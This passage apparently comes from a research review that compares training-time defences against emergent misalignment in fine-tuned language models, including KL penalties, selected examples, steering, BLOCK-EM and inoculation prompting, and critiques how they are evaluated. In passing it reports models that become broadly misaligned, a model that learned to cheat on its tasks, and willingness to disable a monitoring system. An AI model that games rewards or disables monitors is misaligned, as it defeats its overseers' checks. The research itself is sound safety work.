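Selected examples rank first only if keeping the narrow behaviour matters. A developer who cares only about preventing misalignment would choose steering, and at 32 billion parameters even the KL penalty prevented more misalignment than the selected examples did. The results also depend on the amount of added data, as the selected examples removed 96% of the larger model's broad misalignment when 20% was added instead of 5%.

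The order also depends on the strength of each method. Kaczér and colleagues used a steering strength of 5 throughout. On medical advice, a strength of 1.5 would have made steering look much better:

| Method, 7B model, medical advice | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.17% | 29.67% | 1.88% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 1.46% | 49.53% | 1.12% |
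| Selected examples, 5% | 1.48% | 52.35% | 10.62% |

No single steering strength suited every dataset. At a strength of 1.5, steering nearly matched the selected examples on the first two measures and produced far fewer incoherent answers. But at the same strength, broad misalignment was still 7.2% after training on the legal dataset, and half of the general answers were incoherent after training on the code dataset.

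Averages of relative reductions can also be misleading. Training on insecure code made 4.0% of the smaller model's general answers misaligned, compared with 26.3% for security advice, but the average gives the two equal weight. Training the same model on secure code made 1.3% of its answers misaligned, so about a third of the supposed effect of insecure code may come from training on any code.

### The methods side by side

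The next table covers the main ways of targeting a penalty at misalignment, with the ordinary KL penalty for comparison. If a study has no specificity control, such as a random direction, the table gives the closest available comparison.

| Method | What it targets | Needed in advance | Main models tested | Specificity control or nearest comparison | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on task data | Any change in output | Reference model | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 32B | Not applicable | Blocked arithmetic with swapped signs |
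| KL on alignment data | Changes on chosen prompts | Alignment prompts | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2B | Mixing in the same examples | Covers only situations like those prompts |
| Selected examples | Answers that misaligned models find unlikely | Misaligned models, pool of good answers | Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | Random examples from the same pool | Similar mixing left misalignment behind triggers |
| Safety-Direction Penalty | Refusal direction | Paired replies, a trial fine-tune | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B | Other sets of layers | Displacement remained in other layers |
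| Corridor | Named trait in the outputs | Probe questions and prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Random direction, shuffled labels | Shuffled labels worked almost as well |
| BLOCK-EM | 20 causal features | Misaligned model, sparse autoencoder | Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Random and most-shifted features | Misalignment returned in longer training |
| Preventive steering | "Evil" direction | Contrasting system prompts | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 32B | Other steering strengths | Reinforcement learning collapsed |
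| Inoculation prompting | Trait named in the prompt | Description of the trait | Qwen2.5 7B, 32B, GPT-4.1 | Scrambled prompt, first step only | Related prompts brought the trait back |
| Persona projection | Persona subspace | Contrasting descriptions of a writer | Qwen2.5 14B | Random subspace | Narrow behaviour disappeared |
| Gradient projection | Updates that conflict with safety | Safety examples | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B | Other methods with safety data | Weaker when some data was harmful |

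The most-shifted features used to test BLOCK-EM are the most convincing of these controls.

### Later head-to-head tests

A later study, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares added examples with inoculation on GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The researchers fine-tuned it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, a dataset that causes emergent misalignment although its content is harmless. They mixed in either ordinary instruction examples or self-reports, which are answers to questions about the model itself. Self-reports reduced misalignment more than ordinary examples or an "evil assistant" inoculation prompt did. Combining self-reports with the prompt worked better than either alone.

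The result comes from one model and one dataset, and the comparison leaves out the KL penalty and BLOCK-EM. Tagade and colleagues also note that the comparison doesn't account for how much extra training each method requires. At the highest setting, self-reports made up a third of the mixture, which increased the number of training examples by 50%, while inoculation adds none.

Their other experiments show how much the choice of test matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on a harmless task and then on the aesthetic preferences, and scored it on four measures, including truthfulness and willingness to disable a monitoring system. Training first on correct financial or medical advice made the model less truthful but less willing to disable the monitor. General knowledge questions had the opposite effect on both measures. Training the model to recognise its own writing was the only task that improved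 all four measures. A study that used only one measure could therefore have ranked any of these tasks first.

Researchers also disagree about whether a method should remove misalignment within the training domain. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests inoculation at an earlier stage of training. After later training on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time within the training domain and 17% outside it, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the intervention. The paper ranks ordinary inoculation prompting higher because it left less misalignment within the domain and a similar average amount outside. Kaczér and colleagues would count the in-domain difference against inoculation prompting, since they want a defence to keep the behaviour learned in that domain.

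### Response length and data format

A superficial difference between datasets can make a repair look successful. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

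The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky training did make the model misaligned again. The effect on the speed of realignment is less clear, because their abstract reports that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but a chart caption still describes realignment with the matched data. They tested one model on eight questions, with 50 answers to each.

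Answer length could affect the results of any defence that adds examples. The random examples Kaczér and colleagues used partly control for this, because they come from the same dataset as the selected ones. But the selection could still favour longer answers, especially since it removes refusals, which tend to be short. A penalty on unchanged training data avoids this particular problem, because the penalised and unpenalised models learn from the same replies.

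Rao and colleagues also looked for a sharp turn in the LoRA weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later phases had many peaks and troughs. This shows that an internal signal from one experiment may not work as a warning in another, though it isn't direct evidence against BLOCK-EM, which uses activations and steering tests.

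Changing only the format of the training data can have a large effect on misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A defence that rewrites prompts or replies therefore needs a control with the same change of format. Otherwise, the change of format alone could explain a reduction of about half.

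### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A penalty can also reduce misalignment just by making the model learn less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, across several models and datasets, models with a lower training loss on the harmful data were usually more misaligned on general questions. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, but found no run that was substantially better aligned at the same or a lower loss.

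A fair test would therefore compare a penalised model with an ordinary one at the same loss. Suppose ordinary training gives these results:

| Point in ordinary training | Task loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.2 | 10% |
| End | 0.9 | 30% |

A penalised model finishes with a loss of 1.2 and 8% misaligned answers. The penalty seems to have removed 73% of the misalignment if we compare this model with the end of ordinary training, but it removed only 20% if we compare it with the checkpoint from ordinary training that had learned equally well.

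Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that task loss rose only modestly as the BLOCK-EM penalty got stronger, so slower learning probably explains little of their result. Slower learning could explain more of the KL penalty's effect, since the larger model lost well over half of its narrow behaviour under that penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also found that broad misalignment can arise without harmful data. They built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both led to some misalignment, though the downvoted answers led to more. A model trained on good answers is therefore another useful baseline, because a defence may be correcting a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

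### Which questions does the test ask?

Misalignment varies greatly from question to question. Li and colleagues studied 822 real user prompts, chosen because a model told to be evil could answer them harmfully. Before harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After training, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

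That figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the best layer for each model. Even so, the pattern means a test of questions far from the training data would make any defence look good. A stronger test would include questions at several distances, with results reported separately for each group.

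No such pattern appeared when a system prompt was used to make a model evil. Fine-tuning therefore seems to do something different from switching on an evil character everywhere. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that use evil prompts to find their target, but not a decisive one, because preventive steering uses such a target and still prevented nearly all the broad misalignment in the Qwen models.

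Zhang and colleagues found a similar kind of predictability. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. The fine-tuned models' scores also correlated with those of the original pre-trained model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on each of three question sets. With 24 questions, none of the 16 models showed a statistically significant correlation, while with 320 questions, six out of seven did. The usual sets of eight or 24 questions can therefore miss correlations of this size.

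General questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Adding harmless examples in the same format as the harmful ones therefore does not guarantee protection, since the harmless recipes here already shared that format.

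Dubiński and colleagues point out that the method Kaczér and colleagues rank first is also a form of data mixing. Dubiński's team did not test that exact method, and its selected examples might work better than the harmless data they used. Still, its first-place ranking is provisional until someone tests the method with prompts that resemble each harmful dataset.

The ranking of inoculation prompts could reverse depending on whether models are tested with or without the prompts. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Bejjani on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also triggered it most strongly when they were restored at test time. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a better design, testing every inoculated model both without a system prompt and with the training prompt restored.

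### Judges, single runs and tuned settings

Language models score the answers in nearly all of these experiments, and their scores agree only moderately with people's. Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of about 0.6 with GPT-5.4's scores. GPT-5.4's scores also had an average correlation of about 0.6 with those of two other models. Li and colleagues consider GPT-5.4's scoring reliable enough for their purpose. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 40% to 3%.

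However, a shared bias would not cancel out. Kaczér and colleagues warn that a judge may confuse the style of a safe refusal with its length, tone or hedging. When they rescored some answers with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the scores changed, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Ustaomeroglu and Qu averaged two judges, which should help unless both make the same mistakes.

Differences between training runs are harder to dismiss. Kaczér and colleagues list 2.21% broad misalignment for the KL penalty on legal advice in one table and 2.96% in another at the same setting, perhaps because they repeated the run or sampled new answers. That 0.75-point gap is larger than the 0.12-point difference between random and selected examples on security advice.

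Some methods vary much more between runs. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 models against the Hitler persona, changing only the random seed. Under one related test prompt, some of these models never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of their answers. A researcher who did a single run could have concluded that inoculation worked perfectly or that it failed almost completely.

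Researchers tend to choose a method's settings using the same problem on which they report results. Kaczér and colleagues picked the strength of each method after seeing results on the same four harmful datasets. Zhu and colleagues chose their penalty's weight by trying several values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested on separate questions, but their main result still uses a penalty strength picked from a range of values. A developer with new data would have to pick one in advance.

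### Model size and reinforcement learning

Most tests of penalties use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because penalties require access to the weights, activations or full output probabilities. With GPT-4.1, outside researchers can usually change only the data, the prompts and a few training settings. Most of the evidence from larger models is therefore about added examples, inoculation and early stopping.

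Many of the studies also use Qwen2.5, so their agreement may partly reflect properties of that model family. Even within the family, results vary with model size. Inoculation worked much better in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, and the problem that the Safety-Direction Penalty corrects did not appear in the 14-billion one. A ranking of methods based on small models may therefore not hold for much larger ones.

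There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested only harmless school maths on a 3-billion-parameter model. They give the size of the test as 100 problems in one place and 1,319 in another. If it was 100, the margin of error for a single run at 90% accuracy is about six percentage points, so the small differences between ordinary training, inoculation and added examples mean little. The collapse under preventive steering is far too large to be sampling error.

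Inoculation is the only method with some evidence from a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a production reinforcement-learning setup. The model had learned to cheat on its tasks, and the inoculation prompt said that cheating was allowed. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added such a prompt to finished transcripts and used them for supervised training, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task.

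Reasoning in the training data may explain part of the difference. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from another model. With the training prompt restored, 18.4% of DeepSeek's answers to general questions were misaligned when the other model had written its trivia answers without reasoning, compared with 3.1% when the training data included that model's reasoning. The experiment still used supervised training, so it only partly explains the results from reinforcement learning.

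### Use in production

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues state that Anthropic has started training its Claude models with inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts rather than adding a penalty. Dubiński and colleagues also write that preventive steering and KL regularisation against emergent misalignment are not common in production. None of the studies compared here reports that a developer has trained a released model with a penalty aimed specifically at misalignment.
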